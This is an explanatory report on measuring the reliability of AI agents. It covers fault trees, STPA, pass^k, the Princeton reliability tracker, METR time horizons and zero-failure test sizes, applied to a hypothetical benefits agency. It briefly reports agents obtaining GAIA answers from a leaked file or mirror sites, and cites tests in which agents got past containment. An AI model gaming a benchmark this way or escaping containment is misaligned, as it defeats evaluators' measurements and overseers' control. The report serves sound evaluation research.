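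Boston and colleagues used FMEA later in the process, to sort the findings of automated monitors. They planted errors in some of 120 bundles of accounting documents and ran an early-stage audit agent on them 220 times. The monitors could not tell the bundles with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the agent's parts fitted together masked everything else. Fixed rules then sent 243 serious findings to people and 10,210 minor ones to automatic tracking. The documents were synthetic and most of the authors work for one AI company, so the proportions may not hold in a benefits office. But an agency should probably still check that the database, the document reader and the model are properly connected before it counts wrong recommendations.

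A fault tree starts from the event the agency most wants to avoid, called the top event, and works down to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. Engineers then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that can produce the top event. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

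For the benefits agency, the top event is a denial letter to an eligible person. This can happen if the agent wrongly recommends denial and the examiner signs, which is a cut set with two members. It can also happen if the mailing software sends a denial after an approval, which is a cut set with only one. The mailing software needs early attention because nobody checks its work.

The tree can also give a probability. For an AND gate, the rule in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) amounts to multiplying the chance of one event by the chance of the other given that the first has happened:

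P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose the agent wrongly recommends denial in 20 of every 10,000 claims and examiners miss 4% of these mistakes, resulting in 0.8 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims. The mailing software adds 0.1, for a total of 0.9, just inside the target. But if examiners read only the agent's summary, which omits the page of evidence the agent skipped, they might miss half of its mistakes. The total would then be 10.1, about ten times the target. The miss rate therefore has to be measured on claims the agent got wrong, with examiners working as they would in practice.

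### When every part works

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can find possible accidents in which no part breaks. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst looks for control actions that would be unsafe if somebody took them, failed to take them, or got their timing or duration wrong, and works out how each unsafe case could happen.

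In the benefits office, one unsafe action would be to sign a denial before the hospital's records arrive. An examiner might do this because managers penalise open files. The mistake might recur for years because appeal results go to the legal department and never reach the people who maintain the agent. Yet each of the agent's recommendations would have been right given the information in the incomplete file. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) points out, an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards.

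*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems: a Dutch tool that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian insulin controller, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. It found that an AI tool's role can shift with the rules around it. The sepsis tool was supposed to support doctors' decisions, but it constrained those decisions where a hospital made its use compulsory. The benefits agency could cause the same shift by requiring examiners to justify in writing every disagreement with the agent.

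These case studies are evidence that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but they do not show that it prevents harm. STPA also does not produce a failure rate. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which compares it with FMEA, notes that STPA does not focus on reliability or likelihood. The agency could use STPA to decide which events to count, but it would still have to count them to get a failure rate.

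### The general-purpose objection

To measure a system's reliability, somebody has to be able to say what the system is for. A general-purpose model has no fixed function and no fixed operational profile (the kinds of requests it will receive and how often each occurs). Jackson and colleagues argue that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but developers of the most advanced AI cannot.

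A model has no definite failure rate until a profile is specified, because the rate depends on the mix of questions it receives. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of programming questions and 10% of medical ones. If 70% of its questions are about programming and the rest are medical, it fails 3.7% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, it fails 7.3% of the time, even though the model is the same.

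Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, takes the objection further by drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who pioneered STPA's approach to accidents. Physical materials limit what a bridge-builder can attempt, but programmers can keep adding functions until people can no longer understand the design. Leveson thought the worst problems arise when no one is clear about what a program should do or must never do. Dobbe considers general-purpose AI the extreme case and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

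The best reply is to specify the use and the complete system instead of the model. Trail of Bits (2023), a security company, argued for this in its comments to the federal government on AI accountability. It wanted auditors to test an AI system against verifiable claims about what the system is supposed to do. It also proposed borrowing the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. Rismani and colleagues did something similar with image generators. They found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, so they studied the making and publishing of one output, such as a storyboard.

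Dobbe's argument partly supports this reply, because he holds that safety goals make sense only for a whole system in its setting. For safety-critical work, though, he would often prefer a simpler model to a general-purpose one. As a compromise, the benefits agency could use the agent to read medical records and an ordinary program, which engineers can check line by line, to compare earnings with the legal limit.

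The reply works well for the benefits agent. It doesn't matter there that the underlying model can also write sonnets, provided that the agency blocks such requests. But it leaves several things uncovered:

- **Assistants for any purpose.** When a company offers the public a chatbot for whatever they like, no single use exists to specify. The company could specify some uses, such as tax questions, but the boundaries are elastic. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) notes that one could describe the use of the same system as "social media" or as "next-token prediction". A seller could pick whichever description suits its test results.
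- **Actions outside the function.** Pan and colleagues cite security tests in which AI agents got past their containment and affected real systems. A list of what an agent should do says little about everything else it could do, and no list of prohibitions will be complete. Tight permissions help more than a longer list.
- **Silent updates.** *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that models can change without notice, in ways users cannot anticipate or verify. A contract can fix the version, but only if the vendor agrees to keep the old one running.
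- **Shared models.** If disability, housing and veterans' offices all build on the same model, each can specify its own system and none will have specified what happens when one bad update affects all three.

So a specification can support a reliability claim about one system in one job, but no one yet has a way to state such a claim about a model in all its uses.

### Whose intention counts?

The developer of an agent wants it to follow customers' instructions, but the agency's managers may want it to reduce the backlog, and the examiner may want it to help them finish work on time. Dobbe criticises the *International AI Safety Report*, a 2025 survey by 96 experts, for leaving it unclear whose intentions and responsibilities matter when a general-purpose system malfunctions.

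Suppose the law gives applicants 30 days to supply a missing form, but managers instruct the agent to recommend denial as soon as it finds that a form is missing. If the agent complies every time, the developer and the managers could both truthfully say that it works as intended, even though eligible people lose their benefits.

STPA includes these applicants in the analysis because it counts a loss whenever something a stakeholder values is disregarded. But a stakeholder's wishes cannot determine what counts as a failure either, since an ineligible applicant also wants to be approved. The statute and regulations that define who is entitled to a federal benefit are a better standard. The specification should define a wrongful denial by that law, so that managers cannot redefine it by changing the agent's instructions. Private products often have no such external standard. For these, the Trail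 of Bits approach is probably the best available, and a company would be accountable for what it claimed its product could do.

Responsibility for a failure should also fall on the people who had the power to prevent it. Dobbe argues that once a type of malfunction is known, developers can foresee it and should not leave lay users to catch it. He borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements that shift blame onto people who had little power to prevent a failure. The benefits examiner could easily be blamed this way, because she signs every denial. It is fair to hold her responsible for a mistake if she had the full file and no more than 25 decisions to sign that day. If her managers gave her 60, the agency was operating outside its own specification, and the managers should be held responsible.

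## How is the reliability of AI agents measured, and how reliable are they?

Most published tests of AI agents are much simpler than the count of wrongful denials that the benefits agency would need. Testers run each task in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) once and report the share that succeeded. Some researchers also repeat each task to check whether the results agree. Others estimate how long a task can get before an agent's success rate drops to a chosen level, such as 80%. Neither method gives a failure rate for a particular job, but together they roughly indicate how dependable agents are. In a Princeton University study of models released up to May 2026, the most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks, and its stated confidence was little help in distinguishing its successes from its failures.

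### Succeeding in every attempt

The two customer-service agents described earlier both succeed 90% of the time, but testers can tell them apart by giving each agent eight attempts at every task. Agent A has a 10% chance of failing on any attempt at any task. Agent B always fails on refunds, which are a tenth of its tasks, and succeeds on everything else.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
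| Chance of at least one success in eight attempts at a task | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Chance of eight successes in eight attempts at a task | 43% | 90% |

If an agent completes a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding in all of k attempts is p^k. Researchers call this measure pass^k. An agent with p = 0.9 has a 0.9^8, or 0.43, chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

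The at-least-one measure suits a programmer who can try eight drafts and keep the one that works, while the all-of-k measure suits an airline that has to treat eight customers with the same request alike.

Both measures concern repeated attempts at the same task. If an office gives either agent eight different tasks picked at random, all eight will come back correct 43% of the time. For agent B, this is because each task has a one-in-ten chance of being one it cannot do. Agent B is still easier to manage, because a clerk can take over the refunds.

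### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested for this difference and several others. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, and left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

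Each agent attempted every task five times. The group set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so most of the variation came from the rounding and batching effects that Thinking Machines described. In further runs they changed the conditions:

- They reworded each instruction five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
- They gave each call to a tool a 20% chance of meeting a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
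- They changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM".

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

They calculated twelve scores from these runs, all between 0 and 1, with 1 the best.

| Dimension | Score | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, averaged over tasks |
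| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits that would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
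| | Environment | The same ratio for changed data formats |
| | Prompts | The same ratio for reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | The share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
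| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each task where the agent broke a rule |

With five runs, a task scores 1 for outcome consistency if all the runs succeed or all fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence is always the same, it doesn't help a supervisor choose which answers to check, and the agent's discrimination is 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

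The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Safety is scored separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure reliability in the engineering sense, because agents have no agreed definition of failure, no fixed mix of tasks and no bounded operating conditions. They call the scores a working substitute until those are established. An overall score of 0.85 is not a probability, so the benefits agency could use the scores to compare two vendors, but not to check whether either meets the agency's target of one wrongful denial in 10,000 claims.

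### How the agents did

The group publishes its scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

**Consistency.** Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to choose the same types of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Costs also varied between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

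These figures replace lower ones. The group's original formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to any task whose five runs did not all have the same result, and four readers pointed out the error. The range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's blog post about the first version, is therefore out of date. The group also found that some agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they had access to or from websites that host copies, and it blocked both routes for the final version.

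The corrected scores suggest that agents fail less randomly than the tracker's word "unpredictably" implies. The most accurate agent on the tracker completed 80% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.85. Over five runs, an agent with that accuracy would score about 0.5 if it failed at random and 1 if it always failed the same tasks, so the actual score is closer to the second case. If the accuracy and consistency figures come from the same runs, an agent like this that has failed a task once has about a three-in-four chance of failing it again.

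**Robustness.** Most agents coped well with faults and changed data formats, with many scores at or near 1, though the group warns that its tests cover only some of the changes an agent would meet in use. Rewording the prompts lowered performance more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The most accurate agent scored 0.90, so an accuracy of 80% would drop to about 72% when people typed the way they normally do. Several models lost more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a research question on GAIA can search for the wrong thing.

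**Predictability.** Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54. That agent's Brier score, reported so that higher is better, was 0.81, but it would have been 0.84 if the agent had reported 80% confidence after every task.

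This seriously weakens any plan to have people check only the doubtful cases. If the benefits agency sent its examiners the claims on which such an agent was least confident, they would find only slightly more errors than if they checked claims at random.

**Safety.** Newer models broke fewer rules. The five most accurate agents broke a rule in between 1% and 6% of tasks, as judged by a model. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, but 26 airline tasks are far too few to estimate how often they occur.

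### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The group later added four models from 2026 to its tracker and found the same pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The tracker does not include models released since May 2026.

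As a rough check, the table gives the average for the five least accurate agents on the tracker and for the five most accurate.

| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Reliability improved less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than the raw scores suggest. Accuracy more than doubled while reliability rose by about a sixth, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. A fairer comparison is how far each score remains from perfect. The more accurate group's failure rate is 66% lower, and its shortfall in reliability is 44% lower.

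The group's consistency measure also holds down the reliability score. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure, so the least accurate agent on the tracker, which completed 17% of tasks, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for an agent that completed 71%. If an agent improves from zero to four successes in five attempts at a task, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36.

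The Brier score has the opposite effect. An agent that always gave its average success rate as its confidence would score 0.75 if it succeeded half the time and 0.84 if it succeeded 80% of the time. Part of the large rise in predictability therefore only reflects the rise in accuracy. Without that part, overall reliability would have improved even less.

Outside reviewers have questioned the method more than the conclusion. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of scientific drafts, strongly recommends the paper but criticises its equal weights, since a bank, for example, would care more about broken rules than about variable costs. It asks whether some of the twelve scores measure the same thing. It also objects that the predictability scores depend on the confidence agents report, and that nobody has established how reliable the model judging harm is.

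Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. They used two benchmarks and only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each, and other scaffolds might give different results. Agents may also be less reliable in practice than in these tests, because developers often get the best accuracy at temperatures above zero. However, the group chose its measures before running the experiments, so it could not pick the ones that supported its view.

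The most important objection for policy is that reliability might stop being a separate problem once agents are accurate enough, since an agent that never fails is also consistent. In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but they think high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that extending their own results in a straight line would take agents to perfect reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each additional nine of accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, to be as hard to gain as the one before. This pattern is common in engineering, so their expectation is plausible, but they have no data on agents to support it.

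### How long a task an agent can finish

The research organisation METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks and measures each task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter.

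The 50% horizon gets most of the attention. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He is right that few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong. But METR would struggle to measure a 99% horizon with its present tasks, because an agent that reliable would fail only one or two of them, too few for a good estimate.

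A simple model can be used to estimate the missing figures. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. A long task is then a series of small steps, and a fatal mistake in any of them makes the agent fail the task. Engineers use the same constant failure rate, λ, for machines. Under this assumption, the agent's chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−λt).

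The 50% horizon acts as a half-life under this model. A task twice as long has a 25% chance of success, and a task three times as long has 12.5%. The horizon for any other success rate s follows from

horizon at s = 50% horizon × ln(1/s) ÷ ln 2

For 80% success the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

METR estimated time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability for two models from 2025. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports its 50% estimate for Anthropic's model. METR put the same model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* reports METR's 50% and 80% figures for OpenAI's GPT-5. All of these figures come from METR's older set of tasks.

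| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon according to METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The model overestimated the 80% horizon both times, and for Opus 4.5 by a factor of more than three. Uncertainty about the 50% horizon probably does not explain the difference. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and even from the bottom of that range the model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. But the 27 minutes is also an estimate, with its own error.

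Opus 4.5's failure rate also did not rise steadily with task length. According to a comment on the forum post, it succeeded at about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. The same commenter noted that it failed some tasks of less than a minute, which could lower its 80% horizon.

One explanation is that agents fail some tasks however short they are. If an agent always failed 16% of tasks and had a constant failure rate on the rest, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would go with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as METR found. The 16% is an illustration, since almost any model with one adjustable number can match one result. But the explanation also fits the Princeton scores, in which agents mostly fail the same tasks on repeated attempts.

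If the failure rate is constant, Opus 4.5 could reach 99% on tasks of about four minutes and 99.9% on tasks of about 25 seconds, so an office that needs high reliability could get it by splitting work into small pieces. If instead the agent can't do 16% of tasks, however short they are, shortening tasks won't raise its success rate even to 90%. The office would have to find the tasks it fails and keep them away from the agent.

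### The newest horizons

METR's estimates have risen quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months after Opus 4.5. The figures above for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are the latest 80% horizons that can be compared here with the constant-failure-rate model's predictions. A constant failure rate would give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. Applying the ratios between the 80% and 50% horizons of the two earlier models would instead give between one and a little over two hours. These figures for Opus 4.6 are extrapolations, not measurements.

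Even the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The best agents now complete most of METR's tasks, so few are hard enough to show where an agent's limit lies. For many of the longest tasks, METR has guessed how long a person would need instead of timing someone. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

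The tasks are also tidier than most work. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that they are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In an office, one job often depends on another, the goal can change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. An agent that succeeds at a 12-hour programming exercise half the time may do worse on a two-hour job that involves three colleagues and an unclear request.

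Some evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. He finds that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and four months is a short period. But an 80% horizon on real work is closer to what a buyer needs to know than a 50% horizon on exercises, and it would help if more companies published one.

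### How many times to run a test

How reliable an agent needs to be depends partly on whether anyone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who reviews all its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. This is why programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants even though the assistants make mistakes. By the same reasoning, the benefits agency should expect its agent to be much more reliable if it ever stops requiring an examiner's signature.

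The Princeton group has tried to get repeated testing into federal guidance. NIST's draft AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models, concentrates on capability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks the agency to make reliability a standard objective as well. The group wants testers to run each task several times, vary the wording and conditions, and report how much the results differ between runs. It also wants them to release records of what agents did, because a final score does not show whether an agent skipped an identity check before issuing a correct refund.

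The draft treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton group considers repeated runs a basic requirement. Each position is right for a different purpose. A tester with 500 runs available will usually estimate average accuracy better by running 500 different tasks once than by running 100 tasks five times each. But running each task only once cannot distinguish agent A from agent B. An agency with a limited budget could run every task once and then repeat a random sample of them to get a good estimate of the average and a reasonable idea of whether the failures recur.

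## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

If the benefits agency tests its agent on 30,000 claims and finds none wrongly denied, it can claim with 95% confidence that the agent meets the target of fewer than one wrongful denial in 10,000 claims. A target ten times as strict takes ten times as many tests, so testing alone soon becomes impractical. An aircraft system allowed to fail only once in a billion hours would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

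### The zero-failure test

Suppose an agent wrongly denies any given claim with probability p, whatever happens on the other claims. It gets through one claim without a wrongful denial with probability 1 − p, and through n claims with probability (1 − p)^n. Even a poor agent can survive a short test by luck. The tester therefore wants a test so long that an agent exactly at the limit would survive it only 5% of the time:

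(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. If n tests produce no failures, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is the highest rate compatible with the results at that level of confidence.

For a limit of one failure in 10,000 claims, the exact number of claims required is 29,956. Failures during the test or grading mistakes increase that number.

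| What the agency finds | Claims it needs |
|---|---|
| No wrongful denials | about 30,000 |
| One wrongful denial | about 47,000 |
| Two wrongful denials | about 63,000 |
| No wrongful denials, but the graders miss a fifth of them | about 37,000 |

If one failure occurs, the test must include enough cases that a system with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once in n cases. That chance is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74. If graders miss a fifth of wrongful denials, the rate of recorded failures falls from p to 0.8p, and the test needs a quarter more cases.

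The graders need to decide only the denied claims again, because only those can be wrongful denials. If the agency denies six claims in ten, that is 18,000 of the 30,000. At 25 claims a day, one examiner would need 720 working days, and a team of 20 would need about seven weeks. This is expensive, but an agency that decides two million claims a year could afford it.

The agency has to choose its passing rule before it starts testing. Suppose it plans to test the agent on 30,000 clean claims, finds one wrongful denial, and then extends the test to 47,000 claims in the hope of finding no more. An agent whose true rate of wrongful denials is exactly at the limit now has a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

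The zero-failure test is also hard for good agents to pass. An agent that wrongly denies one claim in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 claims without a failure. To give that agent a 90% chance of passing, while still passing an agent at the limit only 5% of the time, the agency would need to test about 255,000 claims and allow up to 17 wrongful denials. A vendor and an applicant will probably disagree about whether the longer test is worth the money.

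### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known requirement for very rare failures, from civil aviation, is fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours of operation, excluding software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable, though it may look absurdly strict. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

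Three billion hours is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft. In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, published an even more pessimistic calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies at once should expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still leave them very unsure of the failure rate.

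Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a tiny chance of failure per input adds up within an hour. A system that handles one input a month could fail on a far larger share of its inputs and still have the same failure rate per hour. If each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see its first failure in 16 days.

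The benefits agent is closer to this exception than to the flight computer. A claim may sit in an office for weeks, but a computer can process thousands of old claims overnight. However, Butler and Finelli point out that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Examiners' time would limit the agency's test long before computer time did.

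Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if someone knows only that a system has run for some period without a failure, there is an even chance that the next failure will come within another period of the same length. An agency whose agent has just passed on 30,000 claims would therefore have an even chance of a wrongful denial in the next 30,000, which at two million claims a year will take less than a week. On the same formula, the chance of a whole year without one is about 1.5%. Passing the test supports a claim that wrongful denials are rare, but the agency still needs a way to find and correct them.

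Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the lowest failure rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for. They reject the common reading of the 1993 argument as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Since 1993, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible, leaving doubt about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly.

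Littlewood and Strigini also describe a dispute among engineers. Some consider it self-deception to put probabilities on design faults at all. Others defend certifying software without any such number because it is impossible to show a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini reply that judging which certification practices work better requires asking how often certified systems fail, which is a question about probabilities. Their reply is persuasive, but it doesn't make the missing evidence any easier to get. When the evidence falls short, they would rather society decide openly whether to accept a higher risk than see the technical case overstated to meet the requirement.

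### What earlier evidence can add

An agency rarely starts from complete ignorance. Bayesian statistics lets it combine an earlier belief, called a prior, with the test results. In the form that Littlewood and Strigini use, two numbers, a and b, describe the prior. After n claims without a failure, the probability of no failure in the next t claims is

((b + n) / (b + n + t))^a

When a is 1, the prior has the same effect as b clean claims that the agency has already seen. If the agency could justify setting b at 10,000, 20,000 new clean claims would give the same 95% bound as 30,000 with no prior.

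This helps when the test falls a little short, but if it falls far short, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure but will test for only 1,000. If the prior's parameter *a* is 1, that person must believe before testing that there is an even chance of 999,000 hours without a failure, so the test supplies only 0.1 percent of the million hours.

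The prior therefore needs evidence of its own, such as the vendor's track record. If all n of a vendor's earlier systems met their targets, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 0.9, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the new system misses its target. This estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A new language model may differ from its predecessor in ways its developer can't list, so an agency should give the predecessor's record only modest weight.

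### Miles without a death

Driverless cars are the most familiar example of this arithmetic. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. According to *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), by the research organisation RAND, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. (The 3/p formula gives 300 million miles for a rate of exactly one death per 100 million. RAND's figure corresponds to a rate of about 1.09.) A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. When RAND made this calculation, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. RAND statistician Susan Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

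A car that is only somewhat better than human drivers would probably fail this test. If its fatality rate were 20% lower than theirs, it would have about a 9% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death. Demonstrating an improvement of that size takes billions of miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that the miles required range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions, depending on the kind of harm and the claim being tested. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

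Other estimates are just as large. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20% improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50%, and 30 billion from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, for 99.9%. It objects that all three models used the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. Better statistics may change these totals, but they can't make up for miles that haven't been driven. The zero-failure formula, which doesn't use the Gaussian distribution, still requires 275 million miles.

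Records from real roads are more useful for common events than for deaths. California's records contain 479 cases of test cars from four companies leaving self-driving mode. The companies' rates imply that their fleets drove about 4.3 million miles, less than 2% of RAND's figure. Even if no one had died over that distance, the fatality rate could still be more than 60 times that of human drivers.

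Pan and colleagues calculate from the same records that exits from self-driving mode per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI, with no clear change at Waymo or Zoox. But an exit is not a crash, and a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over. The records also end in 2019, so they cannot show how safe driverless cars are in 2026.

Larger fleets make the test more feasible, but it still takes a long time. A company whose cars had driven 100 million miles without a death could claim only that their death rate was below three per 100 million miles, a limit about three times the human average. Companies can learn about less serious crashes sooner, because testing for an event 50 times as common takes a fiftieth of the miles. But to infer fewer deaths from fewer injuries, they have to assume that the two fall together.

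### Where the formula breaks down

The zero-failure formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they are drawn from the same mix of cases the system will handle in use, and that the system doesn't change. Tests of AI agents often don't meet these assumptions.

Test cases can be related to one another. The Princeton results suggest that agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. If the agency ran 3,000 claims ten times each, it would have 30,000 results, but an agent that always did the same thing with the same claim would in effect have been tested only 3,000 times. The bound would then be one in 1,000, ten times higher than 30,000 independent tests would give.

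Failures on different claims can be related too. In the California data, Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's about three times as much. When failures come in clumps like this, a test may find no failures only because it missed a clump. The outdated income limit is an extreme example, because one missed update could cause thousands of wrong recommendations in the month after a perfect test.

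The mix of cases can also change after the test. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes except on claims from self-employed people, where it causes one wrongful denial in 200. If they file 1% of claims, the overall rate is one in 20,000 and the agent meets its target. If a recession raises their share to 5%, the rate becomes one in 4,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. NIST's March 2026 report *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* discusses the need for checks after release.

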